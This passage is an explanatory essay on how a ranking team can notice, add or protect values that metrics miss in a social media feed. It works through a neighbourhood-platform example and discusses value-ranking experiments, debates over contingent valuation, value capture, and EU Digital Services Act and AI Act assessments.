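The tenant's post ranks first under one formula and second under the other. The change is an improvement if the team wants residents to be civil, but it makes the feed worse if the team wants them to hear about injustice, since people who have been wronged are often angry. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it, but a classifier can't determine whether the landlord deserves the outrage.

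Diverse Approval instead uses a language model to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find a post. The post needs at least a 3 for both. No actual Republican or Democrat rates it, and the team did not systematically check the model's estimates. From mid-November the ranker also filtered out local politics to focus on national issues. That may suit a national experiment, but on a neighbourhood platform it would exclude the politics that residents share.

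A classifier can also fail to measure what its name suggests. The team had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that classifier after finding that it mostly responded to the length of a comment. It had scored 0.88 on its test data, meaning that it would rank a random comment with nuance above a random one without it 88% of the time. That score was about as good as those of the classifiers for curiosity and reasoning, which the team kept. Poor training data caused the problem, and the test score had not revealed it. Anyone adding a value to a feed should therefore read the posts that a classifier moves up and check whether something trivial, such as length, would explain the choice.

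### Letting users choose the values

The two polarisation experiments added values that researchers had chosen. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, leave the choice to users. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the system ranks posts by

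score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉,

where each *w* is a slider setting and each *v* is the post's rating for that value. People disagree about which values a post expresses, but GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat closer to the average human rating than one person's typically are to the average of the others.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. Participants saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and had to say which was which. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

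| Feed ranked by | Correct choices | Share recognised, if everyone else guessed |
|---|---|---|
| One value important to the participant (141 people) | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider the participant had set | 72.6% | 45% |
| Several sliders the participant had set | 61.5% | 23% |

The last column assumes that people who couldn't tell the feeds apart picked one at random. If *p* is the share who could tell, the share of correct choices is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. By this estimate, people who had moved several sliders recognised their own feed in fewer than one comparison in four. Recognition also varied between values. It was 90% for a feed ranked by caring, but 47% for one ranked by "interpersonal conformity" (not upsetting others).

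For 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the order of posts in their feeds had almost no relation to X's order. X's ranking mostly favoured posts that express personal values, especially pleasure and novelty. The participants' settings moved up more posts about nature, equality and caring for other people.

Each study lasted a single session, so nobody knows whether people who recognise such a feed would keep using it or benefit from it. The system was also limited to a few hundred posts that X had already selected, so if none of them expressed humility, the humility slider had no effect.

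The rating scale also doesn't distinguish a post that contradicts a value from one that doesn't express it, since both get a 0. A cruel post and a weather forecast would both get a 0 for caring. Suppose a resident sets the sliders for caring and personal security to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. A neighbour's offer of a spare cot gets 5 for caring and a total of 5. A post warning about the "suspicious" man in the bus shelter gets 6 for personal security, 0 for caring, and a total of 6, so it ranks above the offer even though she asked for a more caring feed. Lowering the security slider would move the post down, but it would also move down warnings about burglaries. A scale from −6 to 6 would let the system subtract points for cruelty.

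### Signs that a value is missing

Because nobody measures a missing value, the evidence for it usually comes from outside the dashboard. The GPT-4o testers provided such evidence when their judgement of the model disagreed with its good figures. On the neighbourhood platform, a volunteer moderator might find the feed nastier in a month when clicks, replies and satisfaction all rise. The team could ask her for the twenty posts that bothered her most and sort them by what is wrong with each. If fifteen make fun of someone who has no account, the team has probably found a value that its indicators don't cover. If the posts have nothing in common, the feed may seem nastier to her only because she is tired of the job.

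Complaints can also show that a value is missing, especially when they don't fit the categories on a form. If the platform's report form offers "spam", "threat" and "false information", a resident who finds a post humiliating has to choose "other", choose a wrong category or give up. The team should read what people write under "other", and treat a rise in its use as a reason to look for a new category. The Challenge asked whether people had seen content they considered "bad for the world", a question broad enough that someone can answer yes without knowing which value is at stake. The team then has to ask what they saw, because the percentage of people who answer yes doesn't identify the missing value.

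People who leave without explanation are harder to learn from. More than 17,000 people installed the Challenge's extension, but only about 9,400 made it into the final sample, mostly because many soon removed it. The usage data showed when people left but not why. Stray and colleagues suspect that confusion about payment was one reason, because people kept emailing to ask when they would get their money.

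A control group can show whether a particular change is driving people away. In the Challenge, people in the changed and unchanged groups dropped out of the surveys at about the same rate, so the rankers probably weren't the reason. The neighbourhood platform's team could make the same comparison and telephone a few of the people who left. They may mention something that no survey asked about, such as feeling that everyone on the platform already knew each other.

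### Adding the value on a small platform

Once the team knows what is missing, it can add a score for it to the ranking formula and show the new feed to half the residents. Whether it can measure the effect depends on how many people take part. If each group has *n* people who answer one survey, the smallest effect that the team has a good chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

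This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 400 residents in each group, the smallest effect the team could detect this reliably is 0.2, about seven times the fall in polarisation that the Challenge found. Detecting an effect as small as the Challenge's this way would take about 21,500 people in each group. The Challenge needed fewer because it compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes many of the lasting differences between people. The neighbourhood team should do the same, but it would still usually miss an effect that small.

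The team can more easily measure what the change does to the feed itself. If the new formula is meant to move humiliating posts down, two readers could grade the top ten posts from each version for a month, without knowing which version each post came from. This would show whether residents see fewer such posts, though not whether they treat anyone differently. The team should also check what moved up in their place, in case the new formula has buried complaints like the tenant's.

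A survey of residents would still leave out the man in the bus shelter, so the team would have to ask him whether the change has helped him.

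## Handling values that resist measurement

Suppose the man in the bus shelter tells the team that residents now write about him more politely, but still report where he is and what he is doing. The two readers graded these posts well because nobody insulted him. He minds being watched, and the grading scale doesn't measure that. The team can revise the scale, but the feed keeps running while they do, and he may have other objections that are harder to put into words.

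### Six ways to decide without a good indicator

| Option | When it suits | What it costs | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rough number with a range | The value comes in degrees and people accept trade-offs | Readers tend to forget the range | Someone enters a middling score that nobody checks |
| A fixed constraint | An act is wrong whatever it brings, and people can recognise it | The rule blocks some harmless cases and misses new kinds of harm | The company defines the forbidden act so narrowly that it never commits it |
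| A procedural requirement, such as consulting those affected | People disagree about the value but agree on who should have a say | It takes time and doesn't guarantee a good result | The consultation takes place after the decision |
| A veto on qualitative evidence | Experienced people notice a problem before they can define it | Some vetoes will reflect only taste | Nobody who holds the veto dares to use it |
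| Narrative testimony | The harm depends on how someone experiences it | A few accounts are hard to compare or generalise | The team puts a quotation on a slide and changes nothing |
| Not automating the decision | Cases differ and mistakes are serious | It is slow, and depends on who decides | A person approves whatever the software suggests |

A constraint can protect part of a value that nobody can measure. The team could ban photos of people who haven't agreed to appear, and a moderator could apply the ban without knowing how much a photo harms someone's dignity. EU lawmakers similarly banned AI systems that generate intimate material without consent. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists this ban among the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. But the photo ban wouldn't stop humiliating text, and it would block a photo of the man if he went missing, unless somebody could make an exception.

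Anyone who can veto a change needs protection when they use that power. OpenAI has promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence, but an employee who stops a launch may annoy everyone who worked on it. The neighbourhood platform could let its volunteer moderator delay any change for two weeks if she gives her reasons in writing. If she never delays one, the team should ask her which changes she had doubts about.

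Leaving the decision to people may take less time than it seems. If residents write 30 posts a week about people without accounts, and a moderator spends four minutes on each, the work takes two hours a week. A platform with millions of users couldn't do this for every post, but it could for a small category.

### Is some number better than none?

Economists have argued about rough numbers for decades, mostly over damage to nature. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Alaska funded a survey of what Americans would pay to avoid another such spill. The total was about $3 billion, according to Carson (2012), who worked on the study. The survey covered "passive use", the value people place on a coast even if they never visit it. Another group of economists put the direct economic losses at $4 million. Exxon settled for about $3 billion after seeing the survey's results.

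Diamond and Hausman (1994) argue in *Contingent Valuation* that survey figures for what people would pay aren't good enough for assessing damages or for cost-benefit analysis. Because there is no market price to check the figures against, they want the surveys to pass tests of internal consistency, especially an adding-up test. Suppose one group would pay €10 to protect a lake, and a second group, who believe that lake is already safe, would pay €9 to protect another. A third group should then offer about €19 for both. If it offers €11, the surveys fail the test. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed these tests. Defenders of the method reply that the surveys that failed were badly done.

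A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had been more favourable in 1993. It advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that these surveys can be reliable enough to give a court or agency a starting point for setting damages, and it proposed guidelines for conducting them. Hausman reviewed the research again in 2012 and found no progress. Whitehead (2013) called that review selective but said the debate was still open.

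Whether a poor estimate is better than none depends on how officials treat a missing number. If they treat it as zero, an estimate of $3 billion is closer to the truth whenever the true value is above $1.5 billion. But Diamond and Hausman would rather leave such effects unquantified than use the survey figure, and leaving them unquantified doesn't mean treating them as worthless. A judge can consider "large, but we can't say how large" alongside a figure of $4 million. Because a ranking formula can't use that description, the team has to protect such a value in some other way.

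Dignity is a hard test for both sides. Suppose residents would pay €2 a month for a feed that never humiliates the man in the bus shelter, and €2.20 for one that also spares two other people. These answers imply that each extra person's dignity is worth 10 cents, which is absurd. Even consistent answers would show only what his dignity is worth to the residents. Asking him what he would pay is no better, since he has hardly any money. The NOAA panel's more modest defence still has some force here, because the €2 would at least show a company that residents care.

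### Can people measure anything that matters?

The American management consultant Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, goes further than the economists who defend surveys. By measurement he means using observation to reduce uncertainty, so the result needn't be exact. He argues in three steps:

1. If something matters, it makes a difference that people can detect.
2. If they can detect it, they can detect more or less of it.
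3. If they can do that, they can measure it.

Hubbard adds that the first few observations are the most valuable, because they remove the most uncertainty. Suppose the team randomly picks five people whom residents discuss but who have no account. It asks each how often a stranger confronted them last month, and they answer 0, 1, 1, 3 and 8. Each person has a one-in-two chance of being above the median for the whole group, so the chance that all five are above it is 1/32, as is the chance that all five are below it. The probability that the median lies between 0 and 8 is therefore about 1 − 2/32, or 94%. That range is wide, but the team knew nothing before. Getting a random sample is difficult, since the people who suffered most may not want to talk.

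This doesn't justify making up a score out of ten. Hubbard also criticises weighted scoring systems and reliance on expert intuition.

Hubbard's first step is doubtful for dignity. If a resident mocks the man in a thread that he never reads, his life may not change, yet many people would say she wronged him. Hubbard could answer that the post itself is observable and that the team can count such posts. But the team must first decide what counts as mockery, and it cannot settle that by collecting more observations.

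The second step also needs a distinction, between counting violations and justifying them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that something with dignity, unlike something with a price, can't be replaced by an equivalent. A Kantian can still agree that ten humiliating posts are worse than one, so Hubbard has good reason to say the team can count violations. But the team can't work out from the count what gain, if any, would justify a violation.

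### What measuring more can cost

The platform could track neighbours' phones to see who visits whom, and so find out whether they trust each other. This would produce more data than a yearly survey, but residents would lose privacy and might become more suspicious. A camera at the bus shelter could record how often strangers bother the man, but he would be under constant watch, which is what he complained about.

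Publishing the results can also distort how residents behave. If the platform gave each resident a "good neighbour" score, some would answer easy questions just to raise it. Moderators could catch some of this gaming, but a score can also change what people want, even if no one cheats.

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how someone with a rich or still unformed value meets a simplified version of it in their surroundings and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen tells of a couple on holiday who wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits, which are step-counting wristbands. They probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

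Besides this anecdote, Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools, students often chose by visiting schools, talking to people and thinking about what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder studied prospective students' online discussions and found that the rankings came to dominate most students' choices. Some students were responding to employers who care about rank, but most seemed to want the "best" school for its own sake and let the ranking define "best".

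Groups can adopt a metric in the same way. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, people largely ignored the report, and governments became eager to move up the ranking even though doing so brought no concrete reward.

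Nguyen accepts some uses of metrics. Someone can count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel better and stop if they don't. The danger is greater when people keep describing their values as before but judge success only by the number. The platform's team might still talk about belonging while counting every month with more replies as a success. The team could guard against this by regularly setting the figures aside and asking residents whether the platform still helps them feel at home.

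Defenders of measurement reply that values without numbers lose money and attention. Nguyen's own examples support them. Law schools that kept serving poor local communities fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. On the couple's holiday, there was "no Artbit or Friendbit to compete" with the step counter. But a Friendbit would probably count visits or messages, and the couple might start visiting friends to raise their score. This argument for measurement is more convincing for budgets than for people's own aims. A team can use the share of newcomers who got help to argue for more staff without giving residents a score to pursue.

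### What stories record that a price does not

Satterfield tested whether people express more of their values when they respond to stories and pictures. She recruited 175 people through a student newspaper and gave each of them one of seven writing tasks:

- **Logging stories (60 people):** participants read one of four personal accounts for or against logging, in a subtle or an angry tone, and explained how it made them feel.
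- **A conflict (48 people):** a substance in the bark of a rare pine sends half of certain cancer patients into remission, but cutting the remaining trees would wipe out the species. Participants decided what to do and defended it as fair.
- **Photographs (67 people):** participants saw a lone figure in either an ancient forest or a logged and burned area, and wrote a story about what that person was thinking and feeling.

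Satterfield and a second coder sorted the answers into 25 kinds of value, agreeing about 80% of the time. Of the 416 mentions they found, the most common were ecological sustainability (66), the rights of nature and people (61), recreation (40) and spiritual value (39). Economic value and jobs together made up about 5%, although the logging stories encouraged participants to think about jobs.

One participant wrote that harm to loggers' "human spirit" mattered just as much as the loss of forests. If a survey had asked what they would pay to stop logging, they might have named a low sum out of concern for the loggers, and an analyst couldn't have told them apart from someone who didn't care about forests. The written answer shows that they cared about both, which explains their hesitation.

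What people express in stories also depends on how the researcher asks. The photo of the ancient forest produced 25 of the 39 mentions of spiritual value, and the cancer conflict produced 34 of the 61 mentions of rights. Satterfield had no comparison group that named a price, so her study doesn't show how much more people express in stories than in prices. She also acknowledges that her participants came from a university community, and that an official couldn't tell from their answers what to do, since "spiritual value" in a land management plan could mean creating a sanctuary or something else. She therefore suggests combining stories with more structured methods.

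The man in the bus shelter described the harm, which is that strangers can follow his movements. The team can turn this into a constraint, such as a ban on posts that give the current location of someone without an account, and then ask him which cases the rule misses.

### The EU's duty to assess risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on a procedural requirement for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, they must assess what risks their services create, and they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and "serious negative consequences to individuals' physical and mental well-being". Under the law, companies should also test their assumptions with the groups most affected, but it doesn't prescribe an indicator for either value.

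Community well-being does not fit neatly into these categories because the law refers to individuals' well-being. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the European Commission, writes that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes discussion unpleasant or adversarial. This protects lawful political argument, but a company could conclude that it does not have to report a loss of trust between neighbours.

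The Board's report covers assessments from February 2025 to February 2026. In its assessment, X wrote that risks to civic discourse may come from false information, voter intimidation and "hateful entities". That list covers harmful content and conduct but not whether people can still discuss politics with each other. Shein, an online shop, listed unlimited scrolling and compulsive spending as possible risks to well-being. The passages the Board quotes list harms but not how common they are, though the full assessments may contain figures.

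The Board doesn't yet call any company's measures "best" or even "good" practice. It warns that a screen-time tool listed by a company may not work, and that companies that mention consulting outside groups may not have done so in a meaningful way. Some civil society groups want companies to publish the results of A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see different versions of a feature. These results would be better evidence than a list of policies because they compare what happens with and without a change.

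### What regulators used as evidence

The clearest DSA cases concern harms that somebody can test directly. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Temu, an online marketplace, had assessed the risk of illegal products using general information about its industry. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. Customs and market surveillance data also showed high rates of illegal products. Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate.

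Well-being cannot be sampled and tested in a laboratory, so regulators need other evidence of how a product affects it. In July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed how the design of Instagram and Facebook affects users' well-being. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the evidence as Meta's own assessments, internal data and documents, scientific research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. The Commission faults Meta for disregarding information about how much time minors spend on the platforms at night. Night-time use is only a proxy, but it is more closely connected with sleep than total time is. The Commission also criticised Meta's time limits because users can easily dismiss them, a flaw that regulators can check for without measuring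 anyone's well-being.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of these findings as contestable and the decision as partly symbolic. TikTok received a similar preliminary finding in February 2026 and called it an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Both cases were still at the preliminary stage in early August 2026.

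The Commission has opened proceedings against X, Meta and TikTok concerning civic discourse. The TikTok investigation was still open in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and poor data access for researchers. It fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 over illegal products. These fines suggest that regulators find it easier to act on illegal products or inadequate archives than on damage to public debate, but there are too few cases to be sure.

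In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) wants companies to report set metrics for each risk and independent monitors to check the outcomes. This would make it harder to submit a generic assessment like Temu's. But if the metric for well-being were minors' use after midnight, a company could improve it by sending more notifications at 11 p.m. Regulators would need to keep collecting other evidence, such as interviews with teenagers, and change the metric if it stopped being useful.

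### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act requires a similar procedure from organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services. Before first using such a system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. A council that wants software to rank applicants for social housing would have to consider the applicants' rights, even if it has no measure of dignity.

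As of December 2026, these assessments are not yet compulsory. The EU has delayed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so regulators have not yet established through enforcement what they will accept as evidence.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reports that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But an organisation may now refer to the data protection assessment it has already done, and EDRi worries that this could become a shortcut. The council might show that it stores applicants' data securely without ever asking whether they can explain their situation to a person. ECNL, another civil society organisation, objects in *AI Omnibus* that lawmakers made the changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

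### A record of what was left out

An organisation doesn't need a law to keep track of the values it has set aside. The neighbourhood platform's record could fit on one page:

| Value left out of the ranking | Reason | What protects it for now | What would reopen the question | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from being watched, for people without accounts | Measuring it would mean watching them | A ban on posts giving their current whereabouts, and a conversation with some of them twice a year | A stranger seeks someone out after a post | 1 March 2027 |
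| Trust between neighbours | The yearly survey can't show which posts affect it | Two places in the feed that a moderator fills | Fewer residents say they would knock on a neighbour's door | 1 June 2027 |
| Belonging, for people who have left | The team hasn't paid for interviews | Nothing | The team gets a budget, or many more people leave | 1 April 2027 |

The team should record the real reason a value isn't measured, because each reason calls for a different response. More money can fix a missing budget, but it won't help if measuring does harm. If the real reason is that the value would reduce clicks, the team should write that down, since better measurement won't change it. "Nothing" is also a useful entry, because it shows which value has no protection.

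The record can become a formality too, if someone copies last year's reasons and changes the dates. One safeguard is to attach a consequence to missing a review date. For example, if nobody has reviewed the first entry by 1 March, the platform could stop recommending posts about people without accounts until somebody does. The team should also leave room in the record for values it hasn't thought of, and let people without accounts add them.
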